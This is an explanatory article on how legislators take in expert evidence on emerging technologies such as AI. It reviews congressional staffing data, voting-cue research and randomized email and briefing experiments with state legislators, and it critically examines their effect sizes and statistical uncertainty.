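# How legislators take in expert evidence on emerging technologies

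## How information reaches a legislator, and how its effect is measured

Legislators vote on far more subjects than any of them can study. A member of the US House of Representatives may consider farm loans, satellite licences and AI testing in the same month, and depends on other people's reports for most of what they know about these subjects. Some of those reports contain expert information, meaning facts, data or analysis from people with recognised technical or research knowledge of the subject. The rest come from voters, journalists, lobbyists and colleagues, and the member has only a few hours to consider them all. Political scientists study which sources legislators notice and whether noticing them changes a bill or a vote.

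In 1788 James Madison, arguing against annual elections, wrote that nobody can legislate competently without knowing something about the subject of the law (cited by Lewallen, Theriault and Jones 2021). This knowledge is harder to get for emerging technologies because the evidence is recent, independent experts are few, and many of the people who know most work for the companies a law would regulate.

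### From a finding to a vote

In a hypothetical case, a House committee is considering a bill to require watermarks in AI-generated images. A watermark here is a hidden signal that marks a picture as machine-made. While the committee is considering the bill, university researchers discover that anyone with a laptop can remove the watermark. The finding bears directly on whether the bill would work.

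A newspaper may report it, and some readers may write to their representatives. Their letters go first to a junior aide. Senior congressional staff interviewed in 2017 for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study of how offices learn what constituents want, said that aides log the correspondence in a database and tally which subjects people raise and how opinions divide. Offices tend to discount the mass campaigns that advocacy groups organise online, and they rarely use opinion polls on policy. During the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, one chief of staff's office sorted its correspondents into those who wanted to keep the law, those who thought the repeal did not go far enough, and those who supported the repeal. This kind of sorting records which side a writer takes but omits most of the reasons, so a careful letter about why watermarks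 fail would probably reach the member as one more letter against the bill.

Legislators' offices get little mail from voters on most bills, so staff call the interest groups and experts whom a proposal would affect and ask for their opinions. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls this practice "provoked petitioning". Few voters write about technical clauses in AI bills, so the advice an office receives on them may depend heavily on whom the aide happens to know. The study draws on a survey and eighteen interviews, only three of them with Senate staff. This is enough to show that the practice exists, but it is weaker evidence of how common the practice is.

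Lobbyists, meanwhile, take the finding to offices that might welcome it, or bring a rebuttal. The committee may also hold a hearing, and its staff choose the witnesses. Hearings are the most visible channel for expertise, but they allow little time for it. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), from the Committee on House Administration, is the transcript of a subcommittee hearing held in December 2025. Four members attended, each of the four witnesses had five minutes for an opening statement, and the bells for a floor vote rang before the last witness had spoken. Written testimony contains far more detail, and aides are the people most likely to read it. Committee staff can also request a memo from a support agency, a nonpartisan body that does research for the legislature.

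If the committee accepts the point, it amends the bill. Most members of the House are not on that committee and rely on a summary from their own staff, a recommendation from party leaders and brief comments from colleagues on the way to the floor. Many will adopt the position of someone they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. By this stage, all that remains of the finding may be a single sentence about a clause that will not work, or members may not hear about it at all.

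Information reaches state legislators through the same channels as in Congress, but fewer people handle it. Some state legislatures meet for a few months a year and give members little or no staff, while others resemble Congress. This difference is called legislative professionalism, and it covers pay, session length and staff.

### Staff, messages and hours

Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 9,247 House staff in 2023 and 8,831 in 1977, mainly from the chamber's telephone directories. The total changed little, but the mix shifted away from specialists. Committee staff fell by 38 percent, from 1,891 to 1,170, with most of the drop between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee payrolls. Over the whole period, the staff of House officers and officials, who handle work such as security, information technology and legal drafting,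 grew from 271 to 1,190. The average member's office has stayed at about fifteen people, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the district. Some of the eight handle the press and the member's schedule, which leaves a handful of aides to cover every subject before Congress.

The number of messages Congress receives depends heavily on what is counted. In the first half of 2026 the House email gateway recorded 182 million inbound messages of every kind and blocked 51 million, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). A better guide to political mail is the House's platform for large email campaigns, which carried more than 20 million messages in the same six months, an average of about 1,700 a week for each of the 441 member offices. Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, put the total at more than 81 million communications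 to Congress a year in her written testimony to the December 2025 hearing, but she cited no source. For the longer trend, *How congressional offices process constituent communication* gives estimates of 12,500 communications a year to the average House office in the 1970s and 65,000 emails alone in 2020.

Mail also comes in surges, and so do phone calls. Early in 2025, calls to the Senate rose from a typical 40 a minute to as many as 1,600, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Keep calling and emailing Congress, but they may not respond* (2025), which drew on reporting from *The New York Times*. Only a minority of citizens write or call. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the Committee on House Administration that at most one in five of the 1,000 citizens in a survey had contacted their member in the past year.

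Hearings add to the information legislators have to take in. House committees held 600 public hearings and markups (sessions at which a committee amends a bill) between January and June 2026, lasting a total of 1,476 hours, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer. Watching them all would have taken about eight hours a day, including weekends.

Congressional staff report being overworked, though the survey evidence is weak. In *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt 2024), 81 percent of senior staff reported feeling overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 138 of the roughly 2,700 people invited by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, responded, and overworked staff may have been either more eager to complain or too busy to reply. In an earlier survey by the foundation, discussed in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity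 problem*, two thirds of senior staff thought it very important that members have adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, but only 6 percent were very satisfied that they did.

So a researcher with something to report will run into a shortage of attention well before disagreement. Sending more mail does little to fix this. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* argues that tallying sentiment and sending form replies uses up staff time, while correspondence has minimal effect on policy. Advocacy groups now use AI to reach Congress, and since June 2026 the House has offered all its staff a secure chatbot. If AI helps staff read mail faster, the extra mail it helps people write could easily take up the time saved.

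### Whom members consult before they vote

The classic evidence on the last stage comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, who interviewed members of the House in 1969. *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969* (2014), the description that accompanies his data, sets out the method. Kingdon drew a random sample of members, stratified by party group (Southern Democrats, Northern Democrats, Republicans) and length of service, and interviewed each of them several times during the session. He asked about one particular vote, at the time or within a few days, rather than about how they made decisions in general, and traced the steps by which the member had reached it. The unit of analysis was the decision, not the person. The interviews covered fifteen issues and seven possible influences, according to Haston's (1974) review of the resulting book.

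Constituents and fellow members ranked highest among the influences on House members' votes. Interest groups counted for little unless they came from the member's own district, and party leaders, the administration, congressional staff and the media had limited influence, according to the summary in *Voting Decisions in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Giltinan, 2010). Kingdon, in *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, found that members weighed what they heard against their own policy attitudes, and he did not conclude that any one factor dominates.

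The strong influence of colleagues matters most for expert evidence. A member who knows nothing about watermarks can ask one who sat through the hearings. In Kingdon's account, members chose such advisers partly for their knowledge and partly because they already shared an outlook. A technical finding can therefore influence the vote of a member who never read it, if it has already convinced a colleague that member consults.

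Haston noted that the results hold only if members answered truthfully, and a politician has reason to say that voters, rather than a lobbyist, influenced a vote. Parties in the House were also much less unified in 1969 than they are today, so the low rank of party leaders may no longer apply. The ranking does not fully carry over to other chambers either. *Voting Cues in Two State Legislatures* (1985) applied Kingdon's model to 141 legislators in Oklahoma and 147 in Kansas. In both states, legislators mentioned their own personal values more often than any other influence.

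A larger limitation is that Kingdon studied the final vote, after others had settled what the bill contained. Giltinan examined the House votes on health care reform in 2009 and 2010 and found no significant effect of interest groups on how members voted, but found evidence from interviews that the groups had shaped the legislation during drafting. The same limitation applies to the media's low rank, because news coverage may rarely decide a vote and still determine which subjects are voted on, an influence known as agenda-setting.

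### What legislators do with research

Evidence that reaches legislators can serve different purposes. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, spent much of her career studying what governments do with research, and scholars usually condense her distinctions to three. In instrumental use, the kind researchers hope for, evidence directly changes a decision, as when the committee reads the watermark study and deletes the clause. In conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, no decision follows directly, but over some years members come to see marking AI images as an unsolved engineering problem and ask different questions about the next bill. Symbolic use justifies a decision already made, as when a member who opposed the bill from the start to protect a company in the district cites the study during debate. These uses are hard to tell apart from outside. A citation in a floor speech may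 be purely symbolic, and conceptual use may leave no trace that a researcher could find within a year.

The informational theory of legislative organisation explains why a legislature would try to learn at all. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel developed it in the 1980s, and Krehbiel set it out at length in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991). It starts from legislators' uncertainty about what a law will do. In the basic model, the outcome equals the policy plus an unknown quantity, the state of the world, which members can discover only through study that takes time and effort. Every member who dislikes risk gains if somebody does the studying, but no single member has much reason to do it. The chamber solves this by giving the work to committees and rewarding them with influence, for instance through rules that restrict amendments on the floor. But a committee that knows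 more than the chamber can also mislead it. In the model, the committee's advice becomes less informative as its preferences move away from those of the chamber's median member, so a chamber that wants good information should avoid filling committees with outliers. On this view, expertise naturally enters through committees, and its effect on other legislators depends on whether they trust the committee's members.

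*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators lack the resources to work on every cause they support. A legislator may favour twenty causes and have the staff to work on three. By supplying analysis, draft text and intelligence about other members' intentions, a lobbyist makes it easier to work on one of those causes, much as a matching grant makes a project cheaper for a city. The legislator then does more for that cause without having changed opinion. If the theory is right, a study that looks only for changed opinions will miss most of what expert help achieves, and evidence will achieve very little unless a legislator is willing to receive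 it.

### Four outcomes, and how to test for them

Influence on a legislator can mean an effect on attention, belief, position or action, and each needs to be measured separately. Attention means that the legislator or an aide opened the email, clicked the link or came to the briefing. Belief means accepting a claim as true, for example that watermarks are easy to remove. A position is a stated view for or against a measure, and action means sponsoring, amending or voting. A change in one doesn't always lead to a change in the next. A member may read a study on watermark removal and doubt it, or accept it and still support a bill requiring watermarks because a weak one seems better than none. A legislator can also follow a colleague's cue and vote against the requirement without any belief about watermarks. Attention is the easiest to record because software counts clicks, but it is also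 the furthest from a change in law. Click counts also may not show whether the legislator or an aide opened the link.

Observation alone seldom reveals what caused a legislator's beliefs, stated positions or actions. Legislators who attend briefings on AI probably cared about AI beforehand, so comparing them with those who stayed away would attribute existing differences to the briefing. Random assignment removes this problem. A researcher uses chance to decide which legislators receive the material (the treated group) and which do not (the control group), so that the groups are otherwise alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. In a field experiment, legislators receive the material during their normal work, and the researcher compares what the two groups then do. In a survey experiment, the researcher varies what respondents read in a questionnaire and compares their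 answers, which measures beliefs and stated positions but not actions. Because legislators talk to each other, those in the treated group may pass the material to colleagues in the control group, which would make the measured difference too small.

The size of an effect can also mislead. In an invented example, a researcher sends 1,000 emails with a standard subject line to a control group and 1,000 with a new subject line to a treated group. The control group clicks 10 times and the treated group 13 times. The relative effect is the change as a share of the control group's rate, here 3 divided by 10, or 30 percent. The absolute effect is the difference between the two rates, 1.3 percent minus 1.0 percent, or 0.3 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but a 30 percent rise sounds like a success even when it amounts to three extra clicks per thousand emails. If the control group had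 clicked 400 times, the same 30 percent rise would have meant 120 extra clicks.

Those three clicks could also be luck. With 1,000 emails in each group, the 95 percent margin of error around the difference is about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.2. Researchers call this a null result, meaning an estimate they cannot distinguish from zero. It does not show that the subject line made no difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 1.0 to 1.3 percent, the researcher would need about 20,000 emails in each group, but the fifty American states have only about 7,400 legislators in total. Studies of politicians often have too few subjects, especially when the outcome is rare, such as sponsoring a bill on a new technology. The range around a null result is therefore more informative than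 the word "null", because a null result rules out a useful effect only when that range is narrow and close to zero.

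## The 2021 email experiment on AI policy with US state legislators

In late 2021 a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the United States, about AI policy. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email and tracked what the offices did next. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they asked whether a story about AI would attract as much attention as expert information. Stories seem less likely to work for AI policy, since legislators who know little about a technical subject might want the facts first. Governments have acted on a similar assumption, setting up task forces and fellowships to bring in technical expertise.

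### Six emails

The experiment used six versions of the email. Each contained a narrative, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank. Each also framed the issue around either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

In a London School of Economics blog post, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the narratives. One described the growing competition between the United States and China. The other told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert emails contained neutral facts about AI and came with a fact sheet, while the control emails linked to the think tank's website. All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators, which the researchers hosted that December. They measured engagement by link clicks and by webinar registration and attendance. They had registered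 the study in advance, which leaves less room to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

The control emails linked to the website of the organisation that sent them, which an office may never have heard of, while the other emails linked to a story or fact sheet about AI. The experiment therefore tests whether a story or fact sheet draws more interest than an introduction to the sender, which is a fairly easy standard to meet.

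### How large the effects were

Schiff and Schiff report that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and narratives raised it by 34 percent, though they give 30 percent for narratives in their blog account. These are relative increases, and neither the article's abstract nor the blog account gives the control group's rate.

An even split would have put about 2,400 offices in each of the three content groups. At an assumed control rate of 5 percent, about 122 control offices would have engaged, compared with 156 that received expert information and 163 that received narratives. The absolute effects would be 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, or 34 and 41 extra offices nationwide. The true control rate was probably not much below 5 percent, because in a simple comparison of groups this size, a 28 percent rise is distinguishable from chance only if the control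 rate is above about 4.4 percent.

Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives are "just as effective" as expert information, but the data support only the weaker claim that the experiment could not detect a difference between them. With a control engagement rate of 5 percent, the gap is 0.3 points, give or take about 1.4 points. Narratives could have been better by 1.7 points or worse by 1.1, differences about as large as the gain from sending either one instead of the control email. Distinguishing the 34 percent rise for narratives from the 28 percent rise for expert information would have required nearly half of the control offices to engage, a rate no mass email to politicians achieves. Still, the experiment is evidence against the view that legislators ignore anything on AI except technical material, because a very large advantage for expert information should have shown up.

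### From opening an email to reading the research

Five percent may even be high, judging by a similar trial from earlier in 2021. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, recorded clicks from only about 3 percent of state legislators. The trial concerned adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse, neglect and witnessing violence, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction in adulthood. A university researcher emailed the legislators twice, two weeks apart, and the first email reached 6,509 of them.

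The emails came in three versions. One gave national figures on how common these experiences are, and another gave figures for the legislator's own state. The third gave the state figures plus an estimate of what child maltreatment costs the state's child welfare, special education and criminal justice systems. Each email linked to a one-page policy brief. An invisible image recorded when someone opened the email, and an individual link recorded when someone clicked through to the brief.

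| | National data | State data | State data and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened first email | 18.5% | 14.9% | 22.8% |
| Opened second email | 15.2% | 16.1% | 20.9% |
| Clicked in first email | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Clicked in second email | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

In the first email, adding the costs to the state data raised the opening rate by 7.9 percentage points, a relative effect of 53 percent. (Purtle and colleagues report 42.6 percent, which is the difference divided by the average of the two rates.) The subject line probably caused the increase, since it mentioned economic impact and recipients see it first. But the extra openings did not lead to more reading, so the opening rate alone would overstate the effect of the economic evidence. Click rates hardly differed between the versions, and only 16 legislators asked to consult the researcher after the first email and 22 after the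 second.

The effect on openings is also uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same chamber would not pass around different emails. This left only fifty units to randomise, and legislators in the same state tend to respond alike, perhaps because they share an email system that blocks the tracking image. When the researchers allowed for this similarity, the estimates stayed much the same, but the ranges around them widened to include no effect. For the first email, the odds of opening the version with costs were 1.21 times the odds of opening the one with national data, with a 95 percent range from 0.55 to 2.66. For clicks, the range was 0.51 to 1.88, so a large effect on reading is also possible. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect on openings only if one version multiplied the odds by more than six, far more than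 anyone could expect from a subject line.

The results by party are surprising because, in an earlier survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important. In the trial, Democrats opened 28.4 percent of the first emails with costs and 19.3 percent of those with national data, while Republicans opened 17.4 and 17.8 percent. Republicans opened only 11.3 percent of those with state figures but no costs. These comparisons have the same weakness as the main result, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on what politicians say about the kind of evidence they want. The sender may also matter. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to open, click or reply whichever version they got, and Purtle and colleagues note that the results might have differed if someone other than a university researcher had sent the emails.

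### Stories in other trials

Most of the later evidence on stories is less favourable than the AI experiment's results. In five randomised trials reported in *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement* (2024), Elizabeth Long, a prevention researcher at Penn State, and her colleagues emailed federal and state policymakers fact sheets about substance use research, with or without a personal story. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, according to Brennen's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (2025).

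The effect of a story depended heavily on whose it was. When senders wrote about their own experience of substance use, or about why they had chosen to study it, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet, although the result for personal experience was barely statistically significant. When the email told someone else's story, fewer recipients opened it, clicked or replied. Long suggested that policymakers may find a secondhand story inauthentic. The fifth trial complicates this explanation, because emails with a story of lived experience got more replies than the control even when an author of the fact sheet sent them.

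The think tank's narrative emails on AI also told someone else's story, that of Robert Williams, yet they did better than their control. The controls may explain the difference from the Penn State trials. In those trials, every email already offered a research fact sheet, so a story could distract from it or make the message longer. In the AI experiment, the story replaced a description of the think tank. The audiences also differed, since Long's team wrote to politicians who had already shown an interest in substance use and who may not have needed a story to see why the subject matters. If this reading is right, a story helps when the email would otherwise say nothing substantial about the issue, and it adds little to good evidence unless the story is the sender's own.

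A smaller trial in Canada, reported in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (Bochon, Dean and colleagues, 2023), tested whether stories would get policymakers to attend a briefing. The researchers invited 263 elected officials and policy advisers in the Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online session. About half of the invitations included stories of two women affected by public policies. Ten of the 130 people who received the plain invitation attended, compared with 4 of the 133 who received the stories. Fourteen people in each group had accepted, so the gap comes entirely from people who accepted but did not attend. With numbers this small, chance could explain it. The trial provides no evidence that stories increase attendance at briefings.

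Stories can also attract attention without increasing support for a policy. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) report a 2019 survey experiment with state legislators on public spending for childcare. Some legislators read a plain argument for the policy, some read the same argument told through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple struggling to find care for their two children, and others read both messages or neither. The researchers found that narratives could reduce legislators' support, though they had expected the story to win more support than the plain argument. According to Purtle and colleagues, who discuss the result, the narratives raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans.

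The analysis in this experiment included only 623 of the 7,387 legislators whom the researchers invited, and Democrats were overrepresented. The plain message also argued for a policy rather than giving neutral expert information. But this experiment measured legislators' positions, and the AI experiment did not. In their blog account of the AI experiment, Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. That goes beyond their data, because a legislator can open the story of a wrongful arrest and still favour facial recognition.

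### Which offices engaged, and who in them

Schiff and Schiff found more engagement with both narratives and expert information in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. These findings are associations, because the experiment randomized the emails offices received but could not randomize the states they were in. They also rest on differences among fifty states, regardless of how many emails were sent.

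The simplest explanation for the first pattern is that an office with several aides has someone to read an email about a subject that is not yet urgent. Email is an inexpensive way to inform legislators, but it works worst in the legislatures with the least access to information, which Schiff and Schiff point out are arguably those that need it most. The second pattern suggests that demand for basic information is highest before a state has passed its first AI law. A legislature that has passed one may have its own witnesses and contacts, and less use for an introductory webinar.

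In a well-staffed legislature, the person who clicks may well be an aide. Purtle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell legislators from their staff and that their data therefore describe offices. In the Canadian trial, some city councillors in Yellowknife had assistants who monitored their email but had no authority to accept an invitation for them. A junior aide may click only to decide where to file the message.

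All the outcomes in the AI experiment, including webinar attendance, measure only attention. Other researchers have run trials with state legislators that measure positions and votes, and the team that ran the AI experiment later surveyed 129 state legislators about AI policy.

The emails went out about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many legislators had probably never received a message about AI policy. Fact sheets on AI now face much more competition for legislators' attention, but legislators are also much more interested in the subject. The 2021 data cannot show which change matters more. The 28 and 34 percent figures are best read as estimates for a subject that is new to its audience, and they may apply better to the next unfamiliar technology than to AI today.

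### Ethics, economics and competition with China

Offices engaged as much with emails that framed AI as an ethical issue as with those that framed it as a matter of competition, regardless of party, according to Schiff and Schiff. The result surprised them because policymakers so often discuss AI as a source of innovation. This comparison is somewhat firmer than the one between narratives and expert information because it divides all the offices into two groups instead of three. If about 6 percent of offices engaged overall, the experiment would probably have detected a frame that raised engagement by a fifth, but it could have missed a smaller advantage.

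Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied which frames members of Congress chose for themselves and whether they followed the public, whereas an email experiment shows how offices respond to a frame that someone else has chosen. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. He used keyword lists to mark tweets that mentioned innovation and economic growth, ethics, or geopolitical competition. A tweet could fit more than one category or none. He also tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in the weeks when the public did.

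In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary rise, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, or 22 percent above their weekly average. The rise was 20 percent for tweets about innovation, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, though Schiff could not distinguish the last two from zero. He found a similar pattern with a second model, which he used to test whether public attention in one week predicted attention in Congress in later weeks. He concluded that the public influences Congress's attention to AI only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side.

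That "only" overstates the result. The estimates are 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, and the reported p-values imply a margin of error of nearly 0.4 on each, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The study gives no sign that the public has a special influence over Congress on ethical questions, which many advocates of public participation had hoped to see, but it also does not show that the public has less influence on those questions than on economic ones.

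The study also doesn't establish that the public was leading. It is observational, and a product launch or a scandal could prompt both groups to post about AI in the same week. Schiff recognises this problem and also found a small but statistically significant relationship in the other direction, from Congress to the public. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public, and are probably more interested in the technology and the business around it than most voters.

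The share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking the share that discussed innovation. Over the same period, the share of the public's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Congress members' interest in AI ethics therefore probably came from somewhere other than the people tweeting about AI, perhaps from academics, advocacy groups or the press. If state legislators had been hearing from similar sources, their offices would already have regarded ethics as a normal part of AI policy when the 2021 emails arrived, which may be why the emails about ethics did as well as those about competition.

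## Research briefings and lobbying meetings in state legislatures

The 2021 trial of emails on AI policy measured legislators' attention but not their positions. To test whether information changes positions, researchers have to provide it and then record which bills legislators support. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran two such experiments in 2015 and 2016 while he was a doctoral student at Columbia University. He worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a Southern state legislature he has not named, and briefed legislators on bills about veterans. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that the first year's briefings raised legislators' public support for the bills by about 60 percent.

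### One page and fifteen minutes

The first experiment covered sixteen bills, nearly all the veterans' legislation of the session, and 76 of the 99 members of the state house. Zelizer picked four bills at random for each member and gave a briefing on only those four. This produced 304 member-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Every member was in the treated group for some bills and the control group for others, so the comparison is not between keen legislators and indifferent ones. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person.

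Each meeting took about fifteen minutes and went through a one-page report on each bill, covering the problem, the change in the law and the cost. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), on which his articles are based, reproduces one of these reports. The state's college scholarship stopped after a fixed number of credit hours, and students training as military officers reached the limit early because their military courses counted towards it. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The reports named the sponsors but left out polls and the views of interest groups. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

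Zelizer measured support by cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Cosponsoring is a public statement of a position, but it does not oblige the member to work on the bill. Members cosponsored 8.1 percent of bills when they had not been briefed on them and 13.5 percent when they had. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from 1.6 to 8.4. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, a 2022 Niskanen Center podcast interview, Zelizer said that talking to twenty legislators had convinced one to cosponsor a bill. That is right for a single bill, but each meeting covered four bills, so he gained roughly one cosponsor for every five meetings.

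Conditions made it easier for a page of facts to influence members. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the house had no veterans' committee. The legislature had abolished a joint committee on veterans some years before. The median house member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans' bills in the last two-year assembly with that committee and 4.7 percent in the next, without a similar fall for other bills. Members probably knew little about these bills, and few had a reason to oppose help for veterans. A page of facts would matter less on a bill that lobbyists and party leaders had already argued over.

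### The bill with a drafting error

Members may have responded to the content of the briefings, or only to being reminded that a bill existed. Zelizer doubts that the reminder alone explains the effect, because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the house floor (5.8 points) as for bills that did not (5.2 points), and members presumably know about any bill they have to vote on. This is weak evidence because there were so few cosponsorships to compare.

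A drafting error in one of the sixteen bills allowed a better test of whether the briefings worked only as reminders. The error was serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful interest groups, and the briefings on that bill were critical. Cosponsorship was 16 percentage points lower among members who had received the briefing, and support in the floor vote was 17 points lower. The published percentages imply that 5 of the 21 briefed members withheld their vote, compared with 4 of the 55 others. If the briefings had worked only as reminders, they would have raised support for this bill too.

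Those are small numbers, and Zelizer acknowledges that he singled out the bill after the fact. He finds it reassuring that a flaw could put legislators off a bill, but the sponsor had corrected the error before the votes, so some legislators may have withheld their support because of a problem that no longer existed. A warning can easily reach a legislator who never hears about the correction, especially when the technology or the bill is changing quickly.

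The flawed bill also provides the experiment's only evidence on votes, because just six of the sixteen bills reached the floor and nobody voted against the other five.

### Which members moved

The briefings most affected members who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by the share of the sponsor's other bills that a member had cosponsored. At the average level of agreement, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, but it made little difference to members who rarely supported that sponsor.

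Krehbiel's informational theory predicts this pattern, because advice is more credible when it comes from someone with similar goals. The pattern could also arise without any difference in trust, since the same small push could persuade a member who is nearly willing to sign but not a sceptic. Either way, better information moved members further in the direction they already leaned, and Zelizer warns that it can increase polarisation.

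The evidence is weaker for this pattern than for the average effect. Zelizer's main measure of agreement used cosponsorships from the same session, which the briefings might have influenced. When he used cosponsorships from the previous session instead, which excluded new members, the estimates were in the same direction but he could not distinguish them from zero.

In a third experiment in the dissertation, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members randomly chose bills for extra discussion at its meetings. The discussions raised both cosponsorship and votes in favour, and the gains were largest among members of the party opposing the bill's sponsor. The estimates are less precise because the experiment randomised bills rather than pairings of members and bills. Still, the results suggest that hearing about a bill in a bipartisan group can win over people whom a private briefing would not.

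### From one legislator to the next office

Kingdon's interviews suggested that House members relied heavily on colleagues, but interviews cannot show how much. Legislators seek advice from people who resemble them, so two friends who vote alike might have done so even if they had never spoken. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer addressed this problem by using the layout of legislators' offices. Most members shared a suite with one or two others, and their assistants shared a front room. Members had largely chosen their suite-mates, who tended to be friends from the same party and similar districts.

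Suppose Zelizer briefs one member on the scholarship bill but not on a tax bill, and does not brief the member's office-mate on either. The two members are equally close friends whichever bill is under discussion. If, over many such pairs of members and bills, office-mates cosponsor the bill their colleague was briefed on more often than the other bill, friendship and shared ideology cannot explain the difference. It must come from the briefing, which reached the office-mate through the colleague or someone else in the suite.

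Zelizer combined the first year's data with data from a second round in 2016, which covered sixteen more bills. A briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points among the members who received it and by 3.5 points among office-mates who did not. In a blog post, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) puts the indirect effect at 80 percent of the direct one, or eight office-mates for every ten legislators persuaded. In the Niskanen Center interview he said 60 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm either figure, because the 95 percent range runs from 0.4 to 6.6 points for office-mates and from 0.8 to 8.2 points for direct briefings.

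The effect on office-mates also differed between the two years. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018) to the article report an effect of zero in the first year and 6.4 points in the second, when he had arranged the lottery specifically to measure it. The difference could be chance, but all the evidence that unbriefed members followed their office-mates comes from the second year.

Office-mates of the briefed members seem to have waited until they had to decide on a bill, then asked a colleague or copied one. Zelizer gave the briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. Members who received them began to sign more bills in week eight or nine, and their office-mates followed only around week ten or twelve. The effect on office-mates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor, but only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. If members had simply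 passed around the one-page reports, office-mates should have responded sooner and to all the bills. The experiment cannot distinguish asking from copying, so a member who follows a well-informed colleague may have learned nothing about the bill.

Having nearby offices is probably not enough for legislators to influence each other. Zelizer notes that an earlier study by Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used the lottery that assigns offices in Congress and found no consequential influence between neighbours. Unlike the suite-mates in the state Zelizer studied, those neighbours had not chosen each other. The contrast supports Kingdon's view that members pick advisers partly because they share an outlook.

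There is some evidence that cues also affect votes in Congress. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a committee mid-term, often because someone had died or resigned. Joining a committee gives a member and their staff reason to learn its subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member 3.9 more times over a session, Fong told the Niskanen Center. They already voted together 73 percent of the time, which left limited room for an increase. Party leaders chose who filled the vacant seats, so the assignments were not random, but the study measured real votes and covered a wider range of subjects than veterans' affairs.

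Legislators might also take cues from peers in other states, especially on a policy that nobody nearby has tried. Gopal and Desmarais's 2021 *Registered Report* sets out an experiment on this with environmental legislators. They collected fifteen public letters organised by the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators between 2010 and 2020, signed by 761 state legislators, and treated two people as connected if they had signed together more often than chance would predict. Each legislator in the experiment would receive an email about an environmental bill that a connected legislator in another state had sponsored or cosponsored and that had no close equivalent in the recipient's own state. The published plan specifies only a treatment and a control group, with replies coded as positive, negative or neutral, though a study like this might tell a random half of the legislators about the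 peer's support and the rest only about the bill.

The resulting article, *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* (2024), confirms that the researchers varied how much recipients learned about support from others in the network. Its abstract states no result, so the experiment does not yet add to the evidence for cues between states. Most of the signers were Democrats who had already publicly supported environmental causes, so peers had less room to change their positions, and the design is a poor guide to how sceptics would respond.

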